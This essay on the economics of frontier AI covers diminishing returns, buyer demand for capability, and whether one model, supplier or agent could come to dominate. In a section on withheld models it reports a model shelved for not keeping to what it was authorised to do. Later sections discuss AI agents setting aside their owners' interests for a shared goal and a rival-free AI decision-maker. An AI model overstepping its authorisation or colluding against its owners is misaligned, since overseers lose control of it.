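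Raffel doubts that most everyday requests could justify this. Someone who wants a taco recipe does not need a model that can settle open mathematical conjectures. He also cites an example from the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Fable, one of Anthropic's frontier models, to fix a simple fault in an app's interface. Fable built its own framework for running the app and taking screenshots, and ended up changing two lines of styling code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better, and that the extra capability mainly let the user be lazy.

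But skipping the setup can save money. Suppose, using invented figures, that setting up those tools takes a programmer an hour, at $100, and that Fable wastes $10 of computing each time it builds its own. Fable is then cheaper if the programmer has fewer than ten such faults to fix.

Raffel's best evidence is the progress of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to many reports, by July 2026 recent open-weight models that run on ordinary home computers were approaching the usefulness of late 2025's closed frontier models for programming, when paired with good software. He suggests such models may already be good enough for some tasks, and that developers might do better to shrink good-enough models than to keep scaling. He is tentative about most of this and doesn't claim that the plateau has arrived.

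The venture investor Phin Barnes is more confident, predicting in Every's essay collection *After automation* that "good enough" will beat AGI. He expects AI to split into many models that are adequate at general reasoning and exceptional at particular tasks, with most of the profit going to companies that choose the right model for each job. Venture investors make money by backing such companies, and the collection's presenting partners, Lovable and Notion, sell software that runs on other companies' models.

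Barnes's observation that the market for AGI is surprisingly small is weak evidence, because nobody has an undisputed AGI to sell. His forecast also depends on general models more than its title suggests, because each of his specialised models must first be good enough at general reasoning.

### What the last few points of accuracy cost

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, provide some of the clearest figures on diminishing returns. They gave AI models 3,076 questions from four public medical tests and compared the cost and accuracy of twelve of the models. Only four were worth considering on price, because each of the other eight cost more than some model that was at least as accurate. The last column of the table shows the extra cost per additional correct answer when moving up from the previous model.

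| Model | Cost per 1,000 questions | Accuracy | Cost of each extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | $0.05 | 65.2% | |
| GPT-OSS 20B | $0.16 | 77.0% | 0.09 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.27 | 86.8% | 0.12 cents |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | $1.92 | 88.3% | 11 cents |

Accuracy rose by 22 percentage points as the price went from 5 to 27 cents per thousand questions, but by only 1.5 points as the price rose another sevenfold. That last gain is uncertain because the leading models' margins of error overlap on every test. Combining models was also poor value. The best committee of four, chosen with hindsight, scored 1.1 points higher than the best single model at 3.1 times its price.

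The better model can still be worth buying even when returns fall this steeply. Each extra correct answer from Qwen cost about 90 times as much as at the previous step, but still only 11 cents. A hospital that expects to lose even a dollar from a wrong answer should pay that, by the same calculation as for the insurer's misfiled claims, while a student checking practice questions might reasonably decide not to.

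The shape of the curve also depends on the test. A score cannot exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach the top, even if the models keep improving as fast as before. All twelve models correctly answered the same 47% of the questions, so those questions can't be used to tell the models apart. On PubMedQA, which asks whether the abstract of a study supports a conclusion, the best model of 2026 scored 81.6%, hardly more than the 81.2% that GPT-4 scored in 2023, although language models probably learned more about medicine in those three years.

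Nananukul and Kejriwal reduced this problem by removing the multiple-choice options from 2,576 of the questions. Average accuracy fell from 82% to 51%, and larger models' average lead over smaller ones from the same developer grew from 10 points to 13. On the full multiple-choice test, GPT-5.6 Luna led DeepSeek V4 Flash by only one point, and each of its extra correct answers cost about 25 cents. The study's cost figures imply that without the options, Luna led by about seven points, at roughly 2 cents for each extra correct answer. Much of the apparent plateau between those two models therefore came from the multiple-choice format.

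Frontier models are also becoming more expensive to use. Suppose two buyers each spend $1 on the same work today. If their costs follow the benchmark trends that Gundlach and colleagues found, in a year the buyer who always wants the best model will pay $3 to $18, while the buyer satisfied with today's level of performance will pay 10 to 20 cents.

The gap would probably keep widening even if chips stopped getting cheaper, since Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms alone. But benchmarks contain many hard problems that make a model reason at length. Someone who asks a frontier model a short question pays for much less reasoning, so the increase may be smaller for everyday use.

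### What buyers choose

Much of the public evidence on demand comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers can use hundreds of models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) combined OpenRouter's records with data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They rated each model's capability on an index based on eight tests. In December 2025 the best model on sale scored above 0.7, but 90% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less. They concluded that for many uses, the extra capability of a frontier model does not appear to justify its price.

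Developers were nevertheless moving to better models. In January 2025, half of all tokens went to models scoring 0.30 or less, and by December that midpoint had risen to 0.44. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, had scored 0.24. The average price per token stayed about the same, so developers as a group used falling prices to buy more capability instead of paying less for the same capability.

The same two trends appear in 2026. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens go to models below the state of the art. Six models supply most of those tokens, with about 77% of the frontier's performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5. But he also calculates that the best models have improved by two-thirds since November 2025, so the frontier then was at 60% of its 2026 level. A developer who chooses a model with 77% of the frontier's performance is therefore getting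 more capability than anyone could have bought in November 2025. These percentages are only a rough guide to usefulness, because a one-point gain on a performance index may not be worth the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

Many of the cheaper models are open-weight. Raffel's comparison implies that open-weight models trail the best closed models by more than half a year in programming. In December 2025 they supplied only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens, even though they cost almost 90% less than closed models with similar scores. Tunguz later put their share at 69%, counting only named models. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) reports that developers were increasingly replacing expensive frontier models with open ones for easier tasks.

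Demand for frontier models looks weaker when measured in tokens than in spending. If frontier models supplied the other 16% of OpenRouter's tokens at Fable 5's price, and everything else cost 2.5% as much, the frontier would receive 88% of the spending. Vercel (2026), which runs a similar service, reports actual figures for both tokens and spending. In May 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek's share of tokens jumped from under 1% to 17%, but its share of spending stayed near 1%, so customers paid about 20 times as much per token for everything else. Anthropic received 65% of all spending, and 70% to 80% in uses that Vercel considers high-stakes, such as coding agents.

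OpenRouter's customers are not typical. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that its records cover just under 1% of the market for running language models. Many of its users are small software companies that watch prices closely and switch easily. YipitData, which sells market data to investors, found that large companies still strongly preferred frontier models in early 2026.

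Some of that preference may be habit. On Azure in mid-2025, more than half of firms used a single model in a given month, and most of the rest did over 90% of their work with one. A firm that sends every request to its best model hasn't tested which requests need it. If such firms start using routers, they could move a lot of work to cheaper models even if their tasks stay the same.

*State of AI* (2026), which examined 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that a model priced 10% lower than another was used only about 0.5% to 0.7% more. But Demirer and colleagues found that when several companies offered the same open model, a 10% lower price went with about 11% more use. Since buyers evidently notice prices when the product is identical, the weak relationship across different models suggests that many of them will pay more for a model they consider better.

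Users also adopt new models quickly. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that use of a new model rises fast and then levels off within weeks. None of OpenRouter's ten most popular models in December 2025 had existed that February. But many of these upgrades cost nothing extra, so switching doesn't show how much the added capability is worth to users. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, took a large share of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's users at almost the same price.

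### What revenue growth can show

The leading developers' revenue has grown very fast. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure as of September, and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) gives Anthropic's as of the end of July. Both figures are unaudited, come from unnamed sources, and project recent sales over a full year.

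Revenue from selling tokens is the product of three quantities:

revenue = customers × tokens per customer × price per token

If the number of customers triples and each keeps using the same model in the same way, revenue triples without any new demand for capability. Some recent growth is like this. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) reports that in March Anthropic received more than 73% of spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time, up from 50% ten weeks earlier. Spending by first-time buyers reflects wider adoption, although their choice of Anthropic over OpenAI may well reflect the quality of its models.

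Better evidence of demand for capability would be existing customers paying more per token even though cheaper models are available. The evidence for this is mixed. On Vercel's service in May 2026, tokens grew by 20% in a month and spending by 43%, so the average price per token rose by almost a fifth. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, by Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software to businesses, found the opposite over a longer period. Ramp calculated that the price its customers paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. At the September price, customers have to use 69% more tokens than in March to keep revenue from them constant.

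Volume was growing mostly through standard models such as Claude Sonnet, but frontier models still supplied 45% of tokens. Fortune (2026) reports that Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the lower prices both to customers trading down and to price cuts, including an 80% cut by OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Luna. Trading down is what we would expect at a good-enough plateau. Price cuts are harder to interpret, because lower costs or stronger competition could cause them even if every customer wanted a better model.

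Healthy sales of today's models also don't guarantee that the next one will repay its cost. A developer can charge the most for a frontier model before cheap open models catch up. If that takes eight months, a model that cost $50 billion to train would have to earn more than $6 billion a month in that time, on top of its running costs. OpenAI's reported revenue, before any costs, is slightly less than $6 billion a month. Sales would have to keep multiplying to support another fivefold rise in training costs, unless developers found a cheaper way to improve their models.

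### Earlier announcements of a plateau

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found only slightly better than earlier models. Two weeks later, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked whether AI was already about as good as it would be for a while. He argued that developers were getting diminishing returns from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. They had turned to post-training, which refines a pretrained model for particular kinds of task, and he expected this to produce only small improvements.

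Measured capability has risen faster since GPT-5. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the highest score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5, or about 10 points a year. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives OpenAI's September model a score of 167, a rise of about 16 points a year.

METR, a research organisation, measures a model's capability by the length of task it can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-5 at 214 minutes. By May 2026, METR had put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, although it considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable.

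Newport was therefore wrong if he expected little progress over the following year, though he was asking a question more than making a forecast. His argument was also about what engineers could achieve, so the later scores don't show whether customers needed the improvement. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, spoke more directly to customers' needs when he told Newport that he didn't hear many companies saying the 2025 models were much more useful than those of 2024. The rising quality of the models used on OpenRouter during 2025 is only weak evidence against Marcus, because so many of the upgrades were free.

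A claim from 2023 failed for a different reason. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* warned that another tenfold increase in computing would require hundreds of billions of dollars of extra hardware, and quoted analysts calling this "not practical". Yet Nvidia alone now sells more than $100 billion of data-centre equipment in three months. Investors have been willing to pay, but they do not yet know whether users will spend enough to repay them.

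### Tasks with and without a saturation point

Whether extra capability is worth its price depends on the task. Once a cook has a recipe that works, a more capable model can't add much. The same is true of a routine translation once its readers understand it and find no mistakes. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) reports that small and mid-size models match frontier models at simple sorting, extracting facts, answering short questions and filling in templates. They fall behind mainly in multi-step reasoning, ambiguous requests and specialist work outside their training.

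OpenRouter's customers choose models roughly as this would suggest. In late 2025, the models they used had an average score of 0.51 for programming requests and 0.47 for science, but only 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Prices differed even more. Customers paid $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (getting a website to rank higher in search results), compared with $0.17 for translation.

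Search engine optimisation is a contest, though it doesn't demand more intelligence than science. Only one site can come first, so a company gains by doing better than its rivals, however good they already are. When those rivals upgrade their models, a model that used to be good enough no longer is. Financial trading works the same way, because a trader who spots a mispriced share a moment after everyone else earns nothing from it. In research, too, the reward often goes to whoever makes a discovery first.

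Competition can also sustain demand for more capable models in computer security, where attackers and defenders have to keep up with each other. But the advantage may come from the software used with a model rather than the model itself. Raffel mentions a recent AI worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself, which apparently combined a mediocre local model with sophisticated software. A security team might gain more from better tools than from the newest model, at least against attackers of that kind.

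Another group of tasks keeps rewarding improvement because the work has to be right every time. If a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole job, then

probability of finishing correctly = pⁿ

A model that gets 99% of steps right will finish a 100-step job correctly only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 90%, and at 99.99% to 99%. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% is hardly noticeable on a one-step task, but it may determine whether an agent that works unsupervised for hours is usable at all. Although this calculation is too pessimistic for a model that notices and corrects its own mistakes, that skill is also a capability customers would pay for.

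Law fits this account badly. Mistakes in legal work can be very expensive, yet users paid only $0.16 per million input tokens for legal requests on OpenRouter, even less than for translation. Perhaps law firms buy their AI elsewhere, and the legal work on OpenRouter is mostly simple bulk processing. Another possible reason is that lawyers check the results anyway, since a more reliable model saves less when a person has to review every answer.

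### When the last step is worth the most

That last case is a weakest-link problem, in which the part of a job that machines can't do limits the value of automating the rest. The Gradient's essay traces the idea to the economist William Baumol, who noted in the 1960s that the least productive sector can hold back a whole economy. Its example is an economy that produces only opinion articles and buildings. AI could make writing 100 times faster, but people would still need buildings, so the economy might only double in size.

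If AI performs a fraction s of the work on a job k times faster, and people do the rest at their old speed, total speed rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

With half the work automated and k = 100, the factor is 1.98, which agrees with the essay's rough figure. As k grows, the factor approaches 1/(1 − s). This limit rises slowly at first as s, the share of work automated, increases, then very quickly as s nears 1.

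| Share of the work automated | Output compared with no automation | After one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.04 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 11.1 times |
| 98% | 50 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | No limit from human labour |

Raising AI's share of a job from 98% to 99% would double output by halving the work left for people. Going from 50% to 51% would add much less, so someone who measured the benefits at that stage might conclude that further capability was hardly worth buying. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones make a related point about research, where automating most steps has very different effects from automating all of them. The economist Matt Clancy compares invention to a class project in which nobody may leave until every student has finished.

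This complicates the condition for a plateau, which says that improvement stops when its marginal value V′(q) no longer exceeds its marginal cost C′(q). If value rises slowly and later jumps, the condition can hold at a level well below the one where improvement would pay most. A developer at level q₁ would still gain by going on to a higher level q₂ if

V(q₂) − V(q₁) > C(q₂) − C(q₁)

But to get there, it has to fund a long stretch of improvement that customers pay little extra for. Investors may finance this if they expect the jump, which could help explain why they spend so much on AI before the revenue arrives. They may also be wrong about where the jump lies, or run out of money before they reach it.

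The Gradient's essay uses the weakest-link argument as a reason for doubt, because a better language model may not be able to perform the last step. In its laboratory example, AI summarises research papers instantly, but people still have to move liquids between test tubes. A model that wrote perfect summaries would not speed up that step, though a robot might. In other fields, the law requires a person to approve the result. The argument therefore supports paying for more capability only where a more capable model could perform the remaining step, as may be the case in long programming projects.

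### Models withheld for safety

A developer can also decide not to sell a better model it has built. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company shelved the model because it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. That decision is not evidence that buyers have enough capability, just as the ban on supersonic flight over land was not evidence that passengers disliked speed.

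If several developers held back models in this way, the best models on public sale would stop improving, much as they would at a good-enough plateau. Prices would help to distinguish the two cases. If customers still wanted more capability, they should keep paying a high premium for the best model on sale, and developers should expect eager buyers for the withheld models once they had fixed the problem. At a plateau, that premium should shrink, and few people should be willing to pay extra for a newly released model.

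Safety could still contribute to a plateau by raising costs, as noise limits did for Boeing's 2707. Extra testing, monitoring and restrictions on use add to the cost of a frontier model. If they add enough, some customers who would have bought the unrestricted model at its original price may decide that the one they have is good enough.

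## If general AI is favoured, will there be a single general system?

Even if customers keep paying for more capability and general models win most of the work, the world could end up with several general systems, or thousands. A hospital, an airline and an insurer might each rely on a general model without choosing the same one. If they did choose the same one, each copy would still work for a different owner. So the answer depends on whether "a single system" means one model, one copy or one owner.

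### Four meanings of "single"

| Only one | What the world would look like | How it could happen without the others |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Nearly all AI work runs on copies of the same parameters | Rival companies each run their own copy of an open-weight model |
| Supplier | One company sells nearly all access to AI | The company sells dozens of models of different sizes |
| Acting agent | One system pursues goals across many jobs and remembers them all | The agent uses models from several companies |
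| Decision-maker without rivals | Nobody else can block its decisions | A government dominates the world with thousands of narrow systems |

The economics of general models most directly affects how many models and suppliers there are, because spreading a large development cost over many tasks favours a few big base models. It matters less for the number of agents, since a company can run a million separate copies of one model. Whether there will be a decision-maker without rivals, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "singleton", depends more on power than on price.

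### Comprehensive AI services

Drexler's comprehensive AI services model is the best-known account of how AI could become fully general without a general agent. Drexler (2018) presented it in a talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, and followed that with a 200-page report in 2019. The talk's argument is roughly as follows.

1. AI systems come from research and development. Each performs a task that somebody wants done, with limited time and resources, and Drexler calls this a service.
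2. Research and development is itself a collection of fairly narrow technical tasks, so AI can take them over one by one. By 2018, AI systems were already designing some neural networks better than people could.
3. This automation speeds up progress, which then feeds on itself. What improves is a shared stock of tools and methods, and no agent has to rewrite its own program.
4. Developers apply each advance to more tasks. Eventually they have services for almost everything, including the service of developing new services.
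5. The whole collection can then deal with a new task by producing a service for it. General intelligence is a property of the collection, even if every part of it is narrow.

Agents are products in this picture. A self-driving car is an agent, because it plans and acts, but its job ends with the journey. Drexler also describes a translation program that knows a lot about history, chemistry and human motives, because this improves its translations, but only translates text. For large decisions, such as military strategy, he expected planning systems to offer people a choice of plans, because those in charge wouldn't want to give up their power.

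In the report, which came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, Drexler imagined specialised systems supplying specialised services. After GPT-4, he acknowledged that one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He thought his abstract model still fitted, because developers adapt general models to particular roles, and broad ability makes that easier. But he conceded that language models had significantly weakened his argument that a single agent with every ability would be too complex to build. He also now thought people would probably build general agents, although he still saw little extra value in them.

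Language models therefore counted against his expectation that many systems would be developed separately, but not against his claim that general ability doesn't require a single agent. One chatbot model can hold a million separate conversations, each of which is a separate service.

### Can the work be divided?

In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander found Drexler's vision plausible but had three doubts. Some jobs, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from, and people manage them with common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. Agents might also be easier to train than services, if the best training is practice in a simulated world. Finally, thinking may be hard to separate from acting, because anyone solving a difficult problem has to choose what to look at, which books to read and whose advice to seek.

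His doubt about common sense now looks weaker, since language models have learned a good deal of it from text without first becoming agents. The doubts about agents have held up better. Developers now train models by trial and error on long tasks such as fixing software, and coding agents choose which files to open. But most of these agents still work on a limited assignment for one customer, roughly as Drexler expected.

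Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a more detailed case against Drexler in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he doubted that the services would stay separate, because many tasks don't divide neatly. For example, while writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how a service that understood the ideas would pass that impression to another service that wrote the critique.

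Ngo also observed that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of their tasks. If many services need the same faculties, unifying those services should be more efficient. Whatever combines services for each new job must also be fairly general, like Belova and colleagues' coordinator, and able to follow long plans. People could do this at first, but Ngo expected companies to remove anyone who no longer improved the results, including a chief executive who couldn't improve on an AI's strategy. Drexler agreed that such a consolidation would be dangerous.

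Ngo was largely right about shared faculties, as base models have shown, but copies of a model can share faculties without sharing goals or memories. His point about the overseer is harder to answer. An AI that ran all of an insurer's services would have to pursue goals for years, so Drexler's arrangement might put a powerful agent at the head of every large organisation. There would still be many such agents, because no insurer would willingly let a competitor's overseer run its business.

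In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson treats the disagreement as one about "lumps". A service is lumpy if it covers a wide range of tasks and would be much less efficient if split up. Innovation is lumpy if a single advance brings a large part of all progress. Drexler argued that tasks aren't very lumpy, and Hanson had long argued the same about innovation.

Hanson compares lumpy services to a company's choice between making something itself and buying it. Making it tends to be better if the work needs close coordination with the company's main decisions, or if a useful contract would be hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Marx and Engels expected one monopolist to take over each industry, and these monopolists to merge. Hanson says most scholars no longer believe that unregulated firms would grow so large, and he suspects that people who expect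 one giant AI are making the same mistake.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Hanson quotes, replies that in deep learning, training one network on a whole job has tended to work better than dividing the job into parts by hand. He therefore expects a single agent to outperform a set of services at most tasks once someone can build one. Hanson answers that today's networks already have a lot of structure, and that broader ones will need more. That is probably true, but a product with internal structure is still one product, as mixture-of-experts models show.

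The comparison with firms is most useful for identifying what limits size. In the theoretical model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a firm prefers the size m that gives the most per member:

S(m, z) / m

Here z measures how well the members coordinate on average. If the mix of members stays the same, making them more competent doesn't change the preferred size.

An invented formula shows how this can happen. Output per member is A(√m − cm), where A is competence, √m is the benefit of dividing the work among m members, and c is the cost of coordination. Output per member is highest when m = 1/(4c²), whatever A is. If c is 0.05, the best size is 100 members. Making everyone ten times as competent doesn't change the best size, but halving the cost of coordination raises it to 400.

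The researchers stress that their results are not forecasts. If AI works in a similar way, smarter models won't necessarily lead to larger agents, but better coordination might. Yet cheaper communication also helps separate agents deal with one another, so it could encourage them to trade in a market as much as to merge.

### One base model or several?

Barnett replied to Hanson that a base model is an enormous lump, because so many tasks can share its cost. He also expected only a few companies to supply the best base models, because training one costs so much. He thought a developer that used a hundredth of the leader's compute would have almost no customers.

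That last claim may be too strong, given how many of OpenRouter's tokens go to models below the state of the art. But Barnett's point about shared origins doesn't depend on it. He expected most AI systems, however specialised, to be built from a few base models, so a fault in one base model could spread to products throughout the economy.

Suppose 1,000 products each have a 1% chance of containing a certain fault. If their developers built them separately, about ten will have it. If they all inherit it from one base model, there is a 99% chance that none will have it and a 1% chance that all will. The average is ten either way, but a shared base model makes it far more likely that all the products fail together. Barnett added that having few developers would make AI easier to control, which might roughly cancel out this danger.

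Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, provides some evidence on whether one general model would be enough. The analysis covers four models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic on the 14 benchmarks for which OpenAI had published scores for all six. It expresses each score as a percentage of the best score on that benchmark and then takes the average:

average for model a = (100/14) Σ sₐⱼ / bⱼ

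Here sₐⱼ is model a's score on benchmark j, and bⱼ is the best of the six scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 97.6%. A router that always picked the best model would get 100% by definition, and a router limited to Sol and Claude Fable 5 also got 100%.

So a buyer restricted to Sol would lose little on average, but much more on some tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing software, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Sol 64.6%. If this was one of the 14 benchmarks, it accounts for more than half of Sol's total shortfall. That gap matters far more to a software company than to someone who never writes code.

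The comparison has several weaknesses. OpenAI chose the benchmarks and reported the scores, and the table left out every other developer. It also predates Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% to Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles. The pair of models looked perfect in hindsight, with a router that already knew which benchmark each question came from, whereas a real router has to work out the type of task from the request. All six models are general, so the comparison doesn't show how specialists would perform.

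Price gives buyers a stronger reason to use more than one model. Kaliaperumal reports that at the highest effort settings, OpenAI's middle model, Terra, cost 2.6 times as much per task as its small model, Luna, and Sol cost 1.9 times as much as Terra. Sol therefore cost about five times as much as Luna, and scored roughly eight points higher on an intelligence index. Some setting of Luna or Sol always offered better value than Terra. Even a customer who buys only from OpenAI has reason to use both a cheap model and an expensive one.

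A single model would be more likely if it could do easy work as cheaply as a small one, perhaps by using very few of its parameters, and if it was the best in every valuable subject. It is less likely while developers can win customers by training for particular kinds of work, as the Chinese developer Moonshot did when it optimised Kimi K3 for coding agents.

### One supplier

Economists have looked more closely at the number of suppliers. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, argue that spreading the cost of a base model across many markets favours big companies and may increase concentration.

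Yet their revisions show how quickly a lead can disappear. In their September 2023 draft, GPT-4 was far ahead and OpenAI had most of the market. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 in a popular ranking based on users' choices. The top model was expected to win only 55% of comparisons with the second. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Many observers thought that prices barely covered running costs.

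Developers can't survive on such prices forever, because they also have to recover the cost of training. If customers together pay M a year more than it costs to run the models, and each supplier has to spend F a year on training, then

number of suppliers that can survive ≤ M / F

For example, if M is $100 billion a year, it could support five suppliers that each spend $20 billion a year on training. If training costs rose fivefold and M only doubled, there would be room for two. Investors can cover losses for a while, but the market will probably become more concentrated if training costs keep growing faster than sales.

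No single general system had taken over by April 2026. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts 47 developers of language models, up from nine in January 2024. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best quality available at some price rose from two to eight, and models usually kept that position for only a few months. But a developer can qualify with a cheap, middling model, so the eight were not necessarily all competing to make the most capable one.

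The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few large firms dominate it, and expects the risks to competition to grow. The markets for inputs are more concentrated. Nvidia had about 90% of the market for graphics processors in 2023, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. A company that owns both data centres and models can favour its own models or sell the two together.

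User data could also turn a lead into a monopoly. A popular model collects more data from its users, which improves the model and attracts more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) represents this "flywheel" with the ratio η/μ_D, where η reflects how strongly the model benefits from such data and μ_D how quickly the data loses its value. In the paper's theoretical model, the market tends towards a natural monopoly when this ratio is above a certain threshold. The paper argues that the industry is crossing that threshold as developers rely more on human feedback and synthetic data. The OECD figures don't yet show this, although a market can appear to have many competitors until shortly before one comes to dominate.

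Open-weight models make a monopoly less likely, because a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can run one of them instead. Competition law does too, if governments enforce it. A single worldwide supplier also seems unlikely because nearly all leading models come from the United States or China, and neither government would want to depend on a company in the other country.

### Would AIs trade or merge?

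Séb Krier of Google DeepMind thinks that people who imagine one all-powerful AI pay too much attention to supply and too little to demand. In a post that *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025) reproduces, he argues that customers' needs, cost limits and the pursuit of efficiency will lead to many specialised systems, models of different sizes and separate products. He compares AGI to a market or a bureaucracy, which processes far more information than any person could but isn't a single being. He concludes that having one regulator for "intelligence" makes little sense, just as no single regulator oversees "the economy".

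Customer spending supports him on the variety of products and sizes. But many products can share a base model or a supplier, so his argument still allows for a lot of the kind of concentration Barnett describes.

A critic of Krier's view replied that economics applies to people because of limits that AI may not have. People learn slowly, and they have to bargain because they can't see each other's thoughts. An AI that learned contract law could pass on the relevant parameters as easily as a file. The critic thought trade between such minds would make no more sense than trade between the two halves of a brain, and asked why AIs would stay separate enough to need it.

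Others doubted that sharing would be so easy. Parameters are simple to copy between identical models, but it is harder to combine what two different models have learned, and new training can erase old skills. One copy can pass its notes to another, but a model can take in only so much text at once. An AI that accepts parameters from elsewhere also has to make sure they are safe. The critic expected better continual learning methods to solve forgetting, and thought that most jobs require little special knowledge, since people usually become competent within three years.

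Agents would still have reasons to trade even if they shared every skill. Suppose the buyer and seller of a house both use the same model to negotiate. The buyer's copy has the highest price the buyer would pay and must not reveal it to the seller's copy. Their owners want different outcomes, so the copies have to bargain. Computing power is also scarce, and someone has to decide which tasks get it. The merging argument is therefore much stronger for a single model than for a single agent. It would apply to agents mainly if they had one owner, or if they could set aside their owners' interests and pursue a common goal.

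### A market with a generalist in it

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, tested whether an agent with every tool would take over a small artificial market. The agents in it bid for the right to take the next step in a task. The highest bidder pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward for the result. If agent t bids b and earns a reward r, their wealth W changes as follows:

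Wₜ → Wₜ − b + r

Wₜ₋₁ → Wₜ₋₁ + b

Suppose one agent pays 2 to fetch a company's accounts. A second agent then pays the first 5 for the chance to analyse them, and earns a reward of 10 for a correct answer. The first agent makes a profit of 3 and the second a profit of 5, so agents can profit from useful early work even though only the last step earns a reward. Agents also pay rent, and the system removes those that go bankrupt and creates variations of the rich ones.

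In a test of financial research, most agents had only one of four tools, such as a search of company filings. The researchers then added a generalist with all four. The number of generalists rose briefly around the eleventh task but soon fell back to one, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. Qi and colleagues found that the specialists developed precise rules for their own work, while the generalist collected broad, diluted instructions.

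This is weak evidence about real markets, because the researchers ran the contest on only one benchmark, under rules they had designed. It also can't show that specialised models beat general ones, because every agent used the same fixed language model and only the agents' written instructions evolved.

The market's advantage over a single agent was also inconsistent. On a set of mathematics problems, the market averaged 43.9% across runs and scored 57.0% in its best run, while a single agent that could attempt the whole problem scored 51.9%. On the financial test, the market averaged 52.5% and the single agent 45.0%.

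### General ability in a network

If many agents remain, general ability might first appear in the network that connects them. Tomašev, Franklin, Krier and colleagues (2025) call this "patchwork AGI" in *Distributional AGI Safety*. In their example, an agent that is asked for a financial report gets a second agent to find news and filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, then writes the summary itself. The group can produce the report even though no member could do so alone.

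Their economic case for such networks starts with specialised models being cheaper to run, an advantage they think may persist even if frontier prices fall. The network's density then depends on the cost of connecting its parts. Common standards for communication between agents, and between agents and tools, should reduce that cost.

The example works partly because the researchers gave each agent different tools. One general agent with all the tools could also write the report, without having to pass information between agents. Patchwork AGI also becomes less likely to come first as individual models improve. The paper cites a limit of under three hours for the software tasks that most models could complete, but METR has since measured far higher limits. Networks of agents will matter most where separate owners hold the data, tools or permissions, because improving a model doesn't by itself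 give it access to them.

A patchwork AGI might have no clear date of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They also suggest watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Such a cluster might begin to act like one agent even though nobody designed it to. The change could also be sudden if someone introduced a much better program for distributing the work.

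A single agent is more likely to handle many jobs if the jobs depend on a shared memory and are hard to describe in a contract. This is often true inside a company, and perhaps in one person's life, so one agent per company or household seems more plausible than one for the whole world. Separate ownership, confidential information and limits on what an agent may access make a worldwide agent less likely.

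### A decision-maker without rivals

A company with the only good model would have great power, but governments could still regulate it, seize it or cut off its electricity. To have no rivals, it would need a lead big enough to overcome such opposition and long enough to use. Low prices for general models don't give anyone such a lead.

The speed of progress matters more. If two developers improve at the same rate, the one behind stays the same number of months behind. If the leader's capability (on some suitable scale) doubles every four months and its rival's every six, the ratio between them doubles every year. AI that automates research could create such a difference in speed if the leader kept it private, but selling the same AI to everyone would speed up its rivals' research too.

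The economic case for general models assumes that developers make money by selling access to them, and that could change. A developer that could earn more by using its best model itself, for trading or research, might stop selling access to it. The OECD already warns that selective access to the most capable models can favour large established companies. Korinek and Vipra note that if AI could do any cognitive work, and physical work with the right machines, the market for base models would be the entire economy. Control of that market would bring political as well as economic power.

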